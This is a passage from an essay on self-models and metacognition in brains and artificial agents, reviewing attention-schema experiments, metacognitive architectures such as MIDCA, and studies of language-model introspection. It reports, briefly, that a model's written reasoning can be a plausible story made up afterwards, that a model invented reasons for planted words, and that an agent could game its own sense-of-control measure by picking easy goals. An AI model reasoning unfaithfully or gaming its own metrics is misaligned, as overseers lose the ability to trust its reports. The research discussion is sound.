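These theorems imply a self-model only if three further conditions hold. The agent must control something about itself, the best command must depend on the current state of that thing, and the agent must be unable to read that state from its ordinary input whenever it needs it. Attention may well meet these conditions. Even so, the resulting self-model could be part of the loop that controls attention, just as a forward model of the arm is part of the loop that moves the arm.

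### The attention schema

In *Consciousness and the attention schema* (2020), the neuroscientist Michael Graziano compares the control of attention to the control of an arm. The brain maintains a model of the arm's shape, position and likely movements. This model omits the bones and muscle attachments, and can persist after an amputation as a phantom limb. Graziano proposes that the brain has a similar model of attention, the attention schema, which represents where attention is, how intense it is and what effects it is likely to have. Even a correct schema would be a caricature, because the brain doesn't need to represent the neurons that produce attention.

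Graziano also uses the schema to explain why people say they are aware of things. A person can report where her arm is because her brain's model of it is available to thought and speech. She can't report the pattern of blood flow in her brain, since the brain seems to have no model of it. Her model of her own attention leaves out all physical detail, so she describes attention as something ghostly that takes hold of objects. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) distinguishes two inferences here, one from the difficulty of controlling attention to a schema, and another from the schema to reports of awareness. The first could be right even if the second is wrong.

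The schema represents a mental process, but *Illusionism Big and Small* points out that it isn't a deliberate thought about one's mind. It therefore doesn't need the concepts that metarepresentation requires.

The human evidence concerns stimuli that attract attention without awareness. People can't deliberately keep their attention on such a stimulus, and can't suppress attention to it when it is a distraction. Graziano takes this to show that control of attention fails when the attention schema fails. But whatever keeps a stimulus out of awareness might also keep information about it from the processes that direct attention, and then control would fail even if the attention schema were working. In an artificial agent, it is easier to change the schema alone.

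### A window that follows a ball

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small network to catch a falling ball with a paddle. The ball was one black pixel on a 10 × 10 grid, but every other pixel had a 50% chance of turning black at each step. The network could move a 3 × 3 window that removed the noise inside it. The window started on the ball, which fell diagonally and then, from an unpredictable point, straight down. At each of ten steps, the network gained half a point if the ball was in the window and lost half a point if it wasn't. It gained 2 points for catching the ball and lost 2 for missing it.

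The attention schema was a second grid that showed only the window's position. Wilterson and Graziano trained five copies of the network for 150,000 games each. With the schema, the networks kept the ball in the window for about 8.5 of the ten steps (a tracking score of about 3.5 out of 5) and caught about 70% of the balls (a catching score of about 0.8). Networks that never had the schema kept the ball in the window for only about 5.4 steps (a tracking score of about 0.4).

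Performance also fell sharply when the experimenters switched off the schema after training. This is weaker evidence, because a network usually does badly when it loses any input it has learned to use.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that the first grid already showed where the window was, as a clear patch in the noise, so the second grid did not give the network information it would otherwise have lacked. They add that the hundred extra inputs might have made learning harder. They acknowledge that a larger network or more training might have made the schema unnecessary.

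But the patch is not always easy to find. If the ball is in the middle of the window, the 3 × 3 block one column to the right contains the ball, five clear pixels and three noisy ones. One time in eight, all three noisy pixels are blank and the block looks exactly like the window. The network could use its memory of earlier steps to resolve some of these cases, but the second grid showed the window's position immediately. The program updated the grid automatically and it was always correct, so it worked more like a sense of where the window was than a model the network had made. Wilterson and Graziano accept that the grid only described attention, and say that the network had to learn the predictive part of the schema itself.

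### Self-model or extra information?

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating these explanations in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*. Their second grid contained a square that the agent could move freely. The square started at the window's position but didn't have to follow the window after that. The agent also had no memory of earlier steps. The table gives its average scores when half of the pixels were noisy.

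| Condition | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Movable square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square forced to copy the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Trained with the movable square, which then moved at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained with the movable square, which then disappeared | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent learned to use the square and did about as well with it as with a perfect copy of the window, even though the square didn't match the window exactly. Another network, given only the square, could identify the window's position among 64 possibilities 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random. It was right 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81% from both together. Evidently a self-model can be useful even if it is incomplete and not very accurate, as Graziano's theory requires.

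Piefke and colleagues also varied the noise. Without noise, the agent can see the ball everywhere, and with maximum noise, everything outside the window is black, so the window is obvious. Moving the square at random hurt performance most at 50% noise. The benefit therefore seems to come from information that is otherwise hard to get at that moment. This information can be about the agent itself, but nothing in the experiment suggests that this is why it helps.

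The square also gave the agent a simple memory. The agent could record its commands by moving the square whenever it moved the window, much like an efference copy. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a built-in memory might need the square less.

The square may not have represented attention at all. With a tracking score of 3.74, the agent had the ball in its window about 97% of the time, so a square that followed the ball would also show roughly where the window was. Occasionally pushing the window off the ball would help settle this, because only a model of attention should then follow the window.

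In either case, the square served the existing goal of tracking and catching the ball and had no target of its own. The experiment therefore supports a self-model inside a control loop but gives no evidence of a further loop.

### Predicting one's own attention

Later experiments used the attention mechanism of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. This mechanism calculates how much each part of the input should influence the processing of each of the others. In most of these experiments, the network learned to predict its own attention, so the designers didn't have to supply a representation of it.

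*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) compared five arrangements in games where agents had to cooperate to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. The baseline had attention alone. Three others added a second network before, after or alongside attention. In the fifth, the second network predicted the result of attention and could switch parts of it off. The fifth did best, but Liu and colleagues call its advantage marginal and the results preliminary. A version that predicted attention but could not switch any of it off was not among the best. If that result holds up, a self-model must have some control over attention to improve it.

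In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) used a similar design to test whether modelling one's own attention helps with understanding others. They first trained networks to classify pictures of objects such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They then retrained the last part of each network to judge whether a pattern of attention was a real recording from another network or a scrambled version. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

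| Source of the attention pattern | Judge with a schema | Judge without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Network without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 6 percentage points when the judge had a schema, and by 22 when the network being judged had one. The schema's main effect was therefore to make a network easier for another network to judge. It did not significantly change how well networks classified pictures, either on the first task or after retraining on another. The experiment gives no evidence that a network working alone uses its attention better when it has a model of that attention.

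Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour a picture together and penalised them for choosing the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually learned to colour more pixels, while its partner kept colouring only a few. This fits the idea that a network with a schema is easier to predict.

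The networks with a schema could also set parts of their attention to zero, which the others could not. Their recordings included this filtering, which may have made real patterns easier to tell from scrambled ones. To measure how much the prediction contributes, one could test a network that can filter its attention but never learned to predict it.

Even a self-model that issues no commands can change an agent while the agent is learning it. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), networks had to predict some of their own internal activity while doing another task. According to Farrell and colleagues, the networks became simpler and more regular. A network can improve such predictions by getting better at predicting or by becoming easier to predict, as a person can make her evenings more predictable by always staying at home. But the researchers who trained these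 networks chose self-prediction as a goal, so the results don't show that an agent would adopt that goal itself.

*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that matches a transformer's attention pattern to a limited set of learned codes, reconstructs the pattern from the codes and adds the result to the original. In one test, a single network had to classify whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle or whether most of the dots were in the upper half. The module raised accuracy from 78.7% to 96.7%. On a task about the shapes and positions of objects, the best of three versions raised it from 63.2% to 73.2%. On eye disease images, the best version gained only 0.02 points, and the other two did worse than the plain transformer.

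The module also made networks more resistant to one kind of deliberately misleading change to an image, but results for another kind were mixed. The baseline transformer lacked the module, so the gains could come from the extra layers or from compressing attention into a few patterns. A module of the same size that compressed some other signal would be a fairer comparison.

### Is self-monitoring a second level?

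Supporters of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available, see self-monitoring as more separate from this process than these networks suggest. *Hierarchical architecture of conscious processing and subjective experience* (Panagiotaropoulos, Wang and Dehaene, 2020), a commentary on Graziano's theory, calls the two "largely orthogonal". It also argues that people's self-models cover much more than attention and are usually accurate. People can often detect their own errors, estimate how long they took to respond and report how often their attention moved during a search. However, people doing two tasks at once don't notice the delay one task causes in the other.

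As with confidence, a single system could produce these abilities. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues also say that knowing whether a response was correct requires a conscious representation of the intended action. If so, self-monitoring depends on the first level, and the two levels can't be fully independent, even if they are "largely orthogonal". This dependence would fit a semi-hierarchy, though Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues allow that the two levels may share some brain areas.

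Byrnes's essay *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (last revised in July 2026) gives self-models a smaller role. He argues that people learn an intuitive model in which an "Active Self" causes their decisions, and that this model badly misdescribes motivation. In his account, thoughts arise through learned habits, and each has a "valence" that makes it attractive or unattractive. The brain keeps attractive thoughts and plans how to make them come true.

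Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to get up but finds the pillow too comfortable. She would normally say that her real self wants to get up and an urge is holding her back. He argues that the thought of herself getting up and the feel of the pillow both attract her. Only the first is about her, so she attributes it to her self and treats the other as an outside force.

Accurate reports of errors don't contradict this. People often find out whether an answer was wrong, so they can correct a bad model of their own accuracy, but they rarely get such clear feedback about what caused a desire. The two views differ more over whether self-monitoring is a distinct level of processing or consists of learned thoughts that influence behaviour as other thoughts do.

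In Byrnes's account, self-models can affect motivation through associations. The idea of driving to the beach may lose its appeal when it brings traffic to mind, and a thought about oneself can have the same effect. In dissociative identity disorder, a person may make a promise in one identity and fail to keep it in another because the memory of the promise doesn't come back. Plans can also use a self-model to direct attention. So the smoker could find the thought of himself as a non-smoker attractive and plan accordingly, without a control loop above planning. However, Byrnes mostly reinterprets familiar experiences. Unless someone measures valence independently of what people do, almost any choice will fit his account.

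His best evidence for separating self-models from motivation comes from people who say that long meditation has removed their sense of agency. If the Active Self produced their motivation, they should have become passive, but many of them were writing books or pursuing tenure. This is a one-way dissociation, although it relies on self-reports. It also doesn't show that they lacked every kind of self-model, since someone who feels that life just unfolds may still know that she works badly after lunch. For Proust's question, it would be more useful to know whether such people can still set out to change a habit, notice when they are failing and try something else. If they can, valuation control doesn't need the Active Self, though it may still need an accurate idea of how one tends to behave.

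## Artificial agents with one, two or many levels of self-monitoring

Engineers who build programs that monitor their own reasoning have to decide whether the monitoring needs its own level. Some have added one and others haven't, and they can inspect or switch off parts of a program more cleanly than parts of a brain. Their programs therefore show what kinds of self-monitoring are possible with and without an extra level. The programs are weaker evidence about people, because an engineer may add a level just to keep the code tidy.

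### Four ways to arrange the levels

In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 designs for artificial minds that record their own reasoning and use the record to improve. They sorted the designs by which parts monitor which others.

| Arrangement | What monitors what | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate meta level | One level does the task, and another monitors and controls it | 54.1% | MIDCA |
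| Single level | One level does the task and also monitors and controls itself | Nearly a fifth | The BICA family |
| Tower | Each level monitors and controls the one below | One design | SALS, with five layers |
| Federation | Several equal meta levels monitor one another as well as the task level | A few designs | A system by Kennedy and Sloman that defends itself against tampering |

Twenty of the 37 designs use a separate meta level, but this is weak evidence that the arrangement works best. The scheme is Nelson and Narens's, and most of the designers took their ideas from psychology, so many of the 20 probably derive from that one influential theory. Few designers said which arrangement they were using, so one of the reviewers had to classify the designs.

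Tests don't settle the matter either. Researchers reported numbers for the same agent with and without its record of its own reasoning for only six of the designs, or about 17%. Five of the six agents did better with the record. For example, 98% of one tutoring program's recommendations were for resources that were actually available, compared with 71% without the record. The sixth agent generally did worse with the record, except on randomised or smaller versions of its problem. Nobody had compared the designs with one another, and nearly all the tests used games, puzzles or other small simulated worlds. The results support self-monitoring in some tasks but don't favour any arrangement.

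BICA's designers argue that one module examining another isn't true metacognition, because cognition isn't examining itself. This is mostly a dispute about the word "metacognition". BICA processes all its thoughts in one component, but it still keeps a state called "I-Meta" separate from its current thoughts, "I-Now", until it needs to think about itself. Even a single-level system apparently needs some way to mark which thoughts are about the agent, and designers who separate the levels often use the same methods on both.

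### A second cycle for reasoning

MIDCA, short for "metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture", has a separate meta level. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that tends a simulated garden. In the lower cycle, the program perceives the garden, interprets what it perceives, checks whether it has reached its goal, commits to a new goal if necessary, plans and acts. The upper cycle, which is the meta level, has the same six phases, but it perceives a record of the program's reasoning instead of the garden, and its actions change how the program reasons.

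The record alternates between mental states and mental actions. A mental state lists seven things, including the current goal, the current plan and any mismatches between what the program expected and what it found. A mental action is a step such as planning or explaining. The upper cycle contains expectations about these steps, each with three parts:

$$(s_i,\ \alpha_i,\ s_{i+1})$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the mental action, and $s_i$ and $s_{i+1}$ are the mental states before and after it. For planning, $s_i$ should contain a goal and $s_{i+1}$ should contain a plan. If there is no plan, the program's reasoning has gone wrong, regardless of what is happening in the garden.

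Cox and colleagues give an example in which the program has to protect native plants and remove invasive ones:

1. The program sprays an invasive plant with herbicide, and a native plant next to it dies. The program doesn't know that herbicide spreads to neighbouring plants.
2. The lower cycle detects the death, which violates one of its goals, but fails to explain it.
3. The upper cycle expected an explanation after the attempt to explain. It finds none in the record, so it looks for the cause of the failure in a library of known patterns of faulty reasoning.
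4. It then sets itself the goal of learning the missing fact.

If another gardener had been spraying nearby, the lower cycle could have wrongly identified him as the cause, and the upper cycle would not have detected the error. In this example, the upper cycle checks only whether there is an explanation, not whether it is true.

The upper cycle does fairly well on the tests for a control level. It sets its own targets, such as learning a fact, and uses a record of the program's reasoning. It can also fail without stopping the lower cycle, which could still plan and spray if an engineer switched the upper cycle off. But the upper cycle can't run for long by itself, because it inspects each phase of the lower cycle after that phase ends and would soon have nothing left to inspect.

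The goals of MIDCA's meta level also serve the program's task of protecting native plants in a garden. Nolte and colleagues observe that such meta levels rarely represent their goals explicitly, and that the usual goal is to make the lower level perform as well as possible. MIDCA can replace one of its own goals, for example with an easier one when resources are short. This only slightly resembles revising what one wants, because the easier goal serves the same end as the old one. As Cox and colleagues describe it, the program never reconsiders whether native plants are worth protecting.

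### Self-monitoring without a new module

The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt to describe what several well-known designs for artificial minds have in common. It has a working memory for the current situation, long-term memories for facts and skills, and modules for perception and movement. On each cycle, the skill memory selects one action based on the contents of working memory. The original model covered routine tasks but not thinking about oneself.

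*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent can use the same cycle to reason about its task and about itself. The cycle only needs information about the agent in working memory, and the paper proposes three extensions to provide it. Each module reports on its own state, such as a failed search or low confidence in a result. An episodic memory lets the agent recall how it reasoned earlier. Working memory can also contain imagined situations, marked so that the agent doesn't confuse them with the real one.

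In one of their examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves the word "tripe". Its memory for facts indicates that the word is uncommon, but its memory for episodes indicates that the word is very familiar. The agent can't recall any game in which "tripe" was the answer. It reasons that an uncommon word would be so familiar only if it had been an answer before, so it tries another word. The agent learns from the state of its own memory without a second reasoner.

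Whether the proposal adds a module depends partly on how one counts, because Laird and colleagues draw the memory for episodes as a separate box. The architecture Soar already separates memory for facts from memory for episodes, while two others, ACT-R and Sigma, use one memory for both. But a store of episodes doesn't monitor or control anything by itself, so the proposal adds no control level. About six months earlier, *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) had gone further, adding two linked modules, one for emotion and one for "metacognitive assessment". Laird and colleagues say a separate assessment module would be compatible with their proposal.

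Another of their examples bears more directly on Proust's third level. A one-armed robot is putting leftovers in a refrigerator. It opens the door, puts in one item, closes the door, and opens it again for the next. Its instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls what it did, finds that it keeps closing a door it is about to open, imagines having put away one item with more still to store, and learns to leave the door open.

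The robot has revised one of its own dispositions with the same cycle it uses to store food. If such a robot works as described, an agent can revise its habits without a dedicated loop, which is the objection to the fourth premise of Proust's argument. But the case is limited because Laird and colleagues report no experiments with their framework, the habit is trivial, and the instructor supplied the reason to change.

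An agent with a single cycle selects one action at a time, so it has no time to reason about itself when it is busy. Laird and colleagues accept this limitation and note that an urgent task can force the agent to postpone metacognition. A separate level could in principle keep working in parallel, but MIDCA's two cycles take turns, so an agent with two levels may behave much like an agent with one.

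### Two layers and a sense of control

Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, built an agent that monitors itself through the same two layers that control its movement. The lower layer steers and corrects for disturbances. The upper layer is slower, uses more information about the situation and chooses where to go. Each layer has a "sense of control", a number that represents how well things are going. Kahl and colleagues don't claim that the agent experiences anything.

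The lower number rises when movements turn out as intended. If $p$ measures how well the latest movement fits the intended one, the lower sense of control $\ell$ changes by

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+K\,(p-\ell_{t-1})$$

where $K$ determines how much the latest result counts. The upper number, $h$, follows the lower one in steps of 0.1, with one step every 50 ms:

$$h_t=h_{t-1}+\begin{cases}0.1 & \text{if } \ell_t>h_{t-1}\\ -0.1 & \text{if } \ell_t<h_{t-1}-0.1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

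When $h$ falls below a threshold, the upper layer chooses a new goal. Suppose $h$ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and a gust drops $\ell$ to 0.2. After 100 ms, $h$ has fallen only to 0.7. If the gust stops there, the agent keeps its goal. If it continues, $h$ reaches 0.4 after 250 ms and the agent chooses a new goal. The upper layer therefore responds only to lasting trouble and leaves brief trouble to the lower layer, which can deal with it.

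Kahl and colleagues tested the agent in a simple video game. A spaceship descends at a fixed speed, and the agent steers left or right to avoid walls and obstacles while forces push the ship sideways. Some forces are marked by colour, and others are hidden or random. They ran 60 simulations, testing the lower layer alone and nine settings of the full agent in each of six situations.

The agent crashed least when $K$ was 0.5, which gave the two layers equal influence over steering. A higher threshold made the agent change strategy more often, and both senses of control were higher overall, but the agent didn't crash less. This is possible because the lower layer's sense of control measures whether the ship moves as intended, and a ship can move as intended and still hit an obstacle. An agent that aimed to maximise its sense of control could do so by choosing goals that are easy to follow.

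These results are only suggestive. Each setting had six runs, one per situation, and some of the forces were random. $K$ affected both the balance between the layers and how quickly the lower sense of control changed, so it is unclear which effect mattered. The benefit of the upper layer is also hard to measure, because $K$ varied in the agent with only the lower layer but was fixed in the full agent.

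The agent's two layers form a partial semi-hierarchy. The lower layer can run without the upper one, but the upper one can steer only through the lower. The upper layer has separate information about obstacles and coloured zones, but its sense of control adds no new information because it is a slower copy of the lower layer's number. The self-assessment therefore mainly makes the agent slower to react to changes.

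Kahl and colleagues also consider what the agent should do after trying all its strategies. In one proposal, its sense of control falls so far that it changes how it evaluates goals and considers some it had dismissed. This would be the closest any of these agents comes to revising its values. In the version they tested, however, the agent restarts the same list of strategies.

### What monitors the monitor?

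A monitor can also make mistakes, so if every process that can go wrong needs a monitor, the monitor needs one too, and so on without end. According to Nolte and colleagues, designers who use a single level typically give this regress as their reason. The argument isn't decisive, because an engineer can build one monitor and accept that nothing will correct its errors, as most of the designers in the review did. The SALS tower only moves the problem to its top layer, the "Super-Reflective Layer", which nothing monitors.

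In Kennedy and Sloman's federation, two meta levels monitor each other. Each first learns which events normally appear in a record of the program's activity. If an event that always occurred is later missing, it infers that a rule has been damaged and restores the rule from a backup. Kennedy and Sloman point out that a faulty meta level can't detect that the other one is repairing it, so a third would have to monitor the repair. A second monitor also wouldn't help if it missed the same faults as the first.

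A single level avoids the tower, but it must still decide how long to think before it acts. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, review research that treats this as an ordinary decision about costs and benefits. The value of a computation is the expected payoff of the best option after thinking, minus the expected payoff of the best option now, minus the cost of thinking:

$$\text{VOC}=E\!\left[\max_a E[U(a)\mid\text{result}]\right]-\max_a E[U(a)]-\text{cost}$$

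Suppose option A gives a reward of 10 and option B gives 13 or 5 with equal chance. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that acts now should choose A and get 10. If it first finds out what B gives, it gets 13 half the time and 10 the rest, an average of 11.5. Finding out is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 1.5.

The calculation changes if the agent's conclusion about B is right only with probability $q$. When the agent concludes that B pays 13, B is worth $5+8q$ on average. The agent should trust the conclusion only if this is more than 10, so $q$ must be above 0.625. At $q=0.8$, the benefit of thinking falls from 1.5 to 0.7. To decide how long to think, the agent therefore needs a small self-model that represents how reliable its thinking is. The planning loop can use this self-model like any other fact, as with the traveller who knew how many forgotten items a mental check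 would catch.

An agent can also go wrong by valuing one thought at a time. Suppose instead that B is worth the sum of two parts, each 0 or 6 with equal chance. Learning one part can't change the agent's choice, because even a 6 raises B's expected value only to 9. But learning both reveals a payoff of 12 a quarter of the time, which raises the average payoff from 10 to 10.5. If the agent stops whenever the first part is 0, the two checks are worthwhile as long as each one lowers the payoff by less than a third of a point. An agent that considers only the next check will never start. Oh and Gobet mention a planning model by Callaway and others that values each computation partly for the later computations it makes possible.

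Such calculations take time too, so the agent could also calculate whether they are worth making. Something has to end this series without a further calculation, and a fixed rule does so with little computation. Kahl and colleagues set their threshold by hand, and MIDCA runs its upper cycle after every phase, whether or not it is likely to find anything. SCADS, a program that models how young children discover ways to add, tries a variation on its method in 5% of runs. But a fixed rule suits the conditions its designer had in mind. In a calmer or more dangerous world, the agent will keep stopping at the wrong point without any signal that it is doing so.

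A learned rule adapts better. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and others that trains language models to write out their reasoning only when it helps. For a question $x$, a correct answer $y$ and a passage of reasoning $z$ that is $l(z)$ tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the reward is

$$R=\log P(y\mid z,x)-\log P(y\mid x)-\gamma\, l(z)$$

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.005, reasoning that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth up to 277 tokens, while reasoning that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 is worth only about 11. Models trained this way reason longer about hard problems than about easy ones.

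After training, the model follows a habit that was worthwhile on past problems instead of calculating the value of thinking. It couldn't use this formula anyway, because the formula requires the correct answer. Training ends the regress by doing the calculation in advance, but the habit may fail on unfamiliar problems, and a person still chose $\gamma$. People may end the regress in a similar way, since a feeling of knowing can prompt someone to keep searching her memory without calculating whether the search is worthwhile.

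Both solutions end the regress with something the agent follows without examining it at the time. An agent could follow its values in the same way. A third level that revises the agent's dispositions would need standards for doing so. It could get them from training, upbringing or evolution without a fourth level, but a planning loop could also use standards from the same sources. So the regress doesn't rule out Proust's level, but an agent can avoid the regress without that level.

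### Language models inside a program

A language model produces text, so developers who want an agent surround it with an ordinary program. This program gives the model its instructions, carries out the searches or other commands the model writes, and returns the results as text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares the boundary between model and program to Descartes's division of mind and body. The program typically controls when to stop, how often to retry, what information to keep and which tools the model may use. The model receives information about these controls only if the program includes it in the text it sends.

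Part of the agent's self-control is therefore outside the part that reasons, so developers can read the messages, block a tool or change a limit without retraining the model. But the two parts can communicate only through a narrow channel of text, and small changes to its format can alter what the agent does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts this with the brain, where the systems that control action have continuous access to signals about bodily state, arousal and errors in predicting movement.

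A rule in the surrounding program such as "if the test fails, try again up to three times" involves no model of the agent and does not identify what went wrong. The program is therefore not a clear example of a separate level, even though it has its own information and can fail while the model keeps working. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) uses MIDCA as the comparison. In MIDCA, a detected anomaly leads to a diagnosis, which can change the method of reasoning. A log or a safety filter can contribute to self-control, but it is not enough until it can do the same. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) similarly criticizes research on generative AI for often stopping at monitoring and neglecting evaluation, control and learning from the result.

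Retries alone may not be enough. Oh and Gobet cite evidence that language models seldom recover from a poor initial approach, and that their performance drops by nearly 20% when they start with one. Checking the answer afterwards helps little. They propose that the system should first assess how hard the problem is and choose a strategy, as people often do. They haven't tested this, and a better first guess might work as well as a monitor.

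The written reasoning that such a program reads may also fail to describe the process that produced the model's answer. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that this reasoning can be a plausible story made up afterwards. Nolte and colleagues raise the same concern and describe mixed evidence on how well models can assess their own abilities. One experiment found that GPT-4 could identify which skills a mathematical problem required, while another found that language models were poor at estimating confidence in their own answers. To learn whether a model can monitor itself from inside, researchers need to determine its internal state independently of what it writes.

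### Planted thoughts and neurofeedback

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) changed the internal state of Anthropic's Claude models and then asked them about it. Lindsey found the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as bread, and added it while the model was processing something unrelated. He told the model that a thought might be planted, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly identified the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

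In the successful trials, the model reported a planted thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it can't have detected the thought by reading its own answer. But it missed most planted thoughts, even at the best settings. It didn't detect weak ones, and very strong ones tended to make its answers incoherent. Planted thoughts are also unlike anything in the model's ordinary operation, so it may be able to detect that something is unusual without being able to follow its normal reasoning.

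Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the typing experiment in which a computer secretly altered the screen. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model seems to compare what it wrote with a trace of what it was about to write, as a comparator would. The typists relied on the screen, whereas a false trace of an intention was enough to give the model a false sense of authorship.

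Models also have some control over these states. When a model was told to think about an unrelated concept while copying a sentence, the concept was more active internally than when the model was told not to think about it.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. A language model received a series of sentences, each labelled with how strongly it had activated one particular pattern inside the model. From these examples, the model learned to label new sentences and, to some extent, to shift its activity in the direction a given label indicated. It did better with more examples and with patterns that had a clear meaning or accounted for more of the variation in its activity. It could report or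 control only a small part of the total set of patterns.

Some of the monitoring may have a simpler explanation, since models did better with meaningful patterns. If a pattern is active for sentences about honesty, the model can label a new sentence by judging whether it is about honesty, without monitoring its own activity. Lindsey's planted thoughts avoid this problem because nothing in the text reveals them. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both experiments, so the results don't set an upper limit on what a language model can detect.

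### Checking one's own plans and values

These experiments show that a network can have some access to its own states without a component built for that purpose. They don't show whether the network developed a separate monitor during training, because a single process could both use a state and report it. They also provide little evidence about targets. The models reported and changed their states in response to prompts, and nothing suggests that they would have kept a state steady to meet a target of their own.

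An agent that has to check its own plans and values needs considerably more than this. It would have to detect what is actually influencing its choice, which may differ from the reasons it writes down. A model that notices one planted concept in five would miss most of these influences if it detected them no more often. It may do worse, since a value probably affects many decisions slightly instead of appearing as one strong pattern. If the same network makes the plan and judges it, a distorted value can affect both steps. A separate checker avoids this only if it doesn't share the distortion.

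Engineers could test for something closer to Proust's third level by secretly increasing the weight an agent gives to one goal, such as finishing quickly. They could then see whether the agent detects the change, judges it against its other values and reverses it, even between tasks, when doing so serves no current plan. If it did so reliably, it would be controlling its own dispositions. They could then examine the network to see whether a distinct part of it is responsible or whether the agent used its ordinary planning, as the robot at the refrigerator did.

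The surrounding program could produce the same behaviour much more simply by restoring the original weights every night. This separate loop would have its own target and could keep the agent's values steady for years without a self-model. But it would undo improvements as well as damage, because it could not distinguish between them.
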